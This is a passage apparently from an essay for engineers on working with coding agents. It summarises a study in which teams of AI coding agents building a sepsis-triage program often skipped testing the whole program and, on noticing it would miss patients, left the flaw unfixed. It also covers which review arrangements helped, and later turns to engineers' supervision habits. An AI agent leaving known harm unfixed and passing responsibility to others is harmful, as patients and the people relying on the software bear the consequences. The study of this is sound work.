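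The question of ownership also arises among agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent divided programming tasks among eight coding agents. In one, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

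With the three most capable models tested, teams caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. With the other two, the gap was five points or less. Team members were less likely to run the complete program, and when they noticed it would miss patients, they were less likely to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. Similarly, an agent assigned only the web form might notice that the mobile app has no spending limit and leave the problem to the others.

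Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coding agent a separate reviewer, having the agents review one another's work, and having the manager review it, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't solve the problem either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows estimates for some of these arrangements across all five models.

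| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing the whole program, noticing harm and trying to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

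The safety lead seems to work because someone then tests and repairs the whole program. The document doesn't make anyone more likely to do that, and probably makes each agent more cautious within its own part of the program.

The percentages in the last column are less certain than the gains, because another AI model labelled the agents' actions from the transcripts, and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways too. In a second task, recommending news articles, the lead and the document together again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. All the models were Anthropic's. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients, so a higher score reflects a safer compromise, not just better programming.

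No human supervised these teams, so the study doesn't show what an engineer would have caught. But it gives her a reason not to treat eight agents that review one another as eight independent checks. She could assign one agent to test the finished spending limit as a whole, or test it herself. She could also give the whole task to a single agent, which did almost as well in the study as a team with a safety lead.

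### Practices that protect concentration

Using a single agent also leaves an engineer less to keep track of. In *Slowing Down in the Age of Coding Agents*, a developer usually runs one or two tasks and feels no pressure to add more. Thinking hard about the shape of the program already takes up most of their attention and "can't be parallelized". One reader suggested discussing ideas for the same problem with a second agent while the first one writes.

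Luu has kept more agents busy without watching them. On personal projects, he queued up batches of instructions on two laptops and checked the results a handful of times a day, often just before bed and on waking. This resembles the office hours that Graham kept for start-up founders. However, Luu finds agents much more productive when he sits at the keyboard correcting them. After several days alone, they drift and do far less useful work than they would with a daily check.

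For one data analysis, Luu estimates that steering an agent would have taken one to three hours of his time, spread between other work. Instead, he let agents keep working on an answer he knew would be wrong and corrected it occasionally. After a few days, he had an acceptable result that had taken about five minutes of his attention. This approach suits work that nobody is waiting for and whose errors the engineer can recognise quickly. An engineer could hardly supervise a change to live payment code this way unless it stayed unreleased until she had checked it.

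None of these writers measured their concentration, and nobody has compared engineers who adopt such habits with those who don't. Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond programmers. Roytburg cites the company ActivTrak's analysis of 164,000 workers, in which time spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9 percent after people adopted AI tools. Other changes at work could have contributed to the fall.

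An engineer who protects her afternoons may delay her team less than she fears. Participants in Engelberg described teams that track "two clocks", one for producing code and one for waiting on decisions. Developers were producing far more, but the time from start to finish hadn't improved because teams were waiting for someone to decide what to build. If the payment company still hasn't decided what counts as a day, a sixth agent won't get the spending limit to customers any sooner, but an uninterrupted hour spent on that question might.
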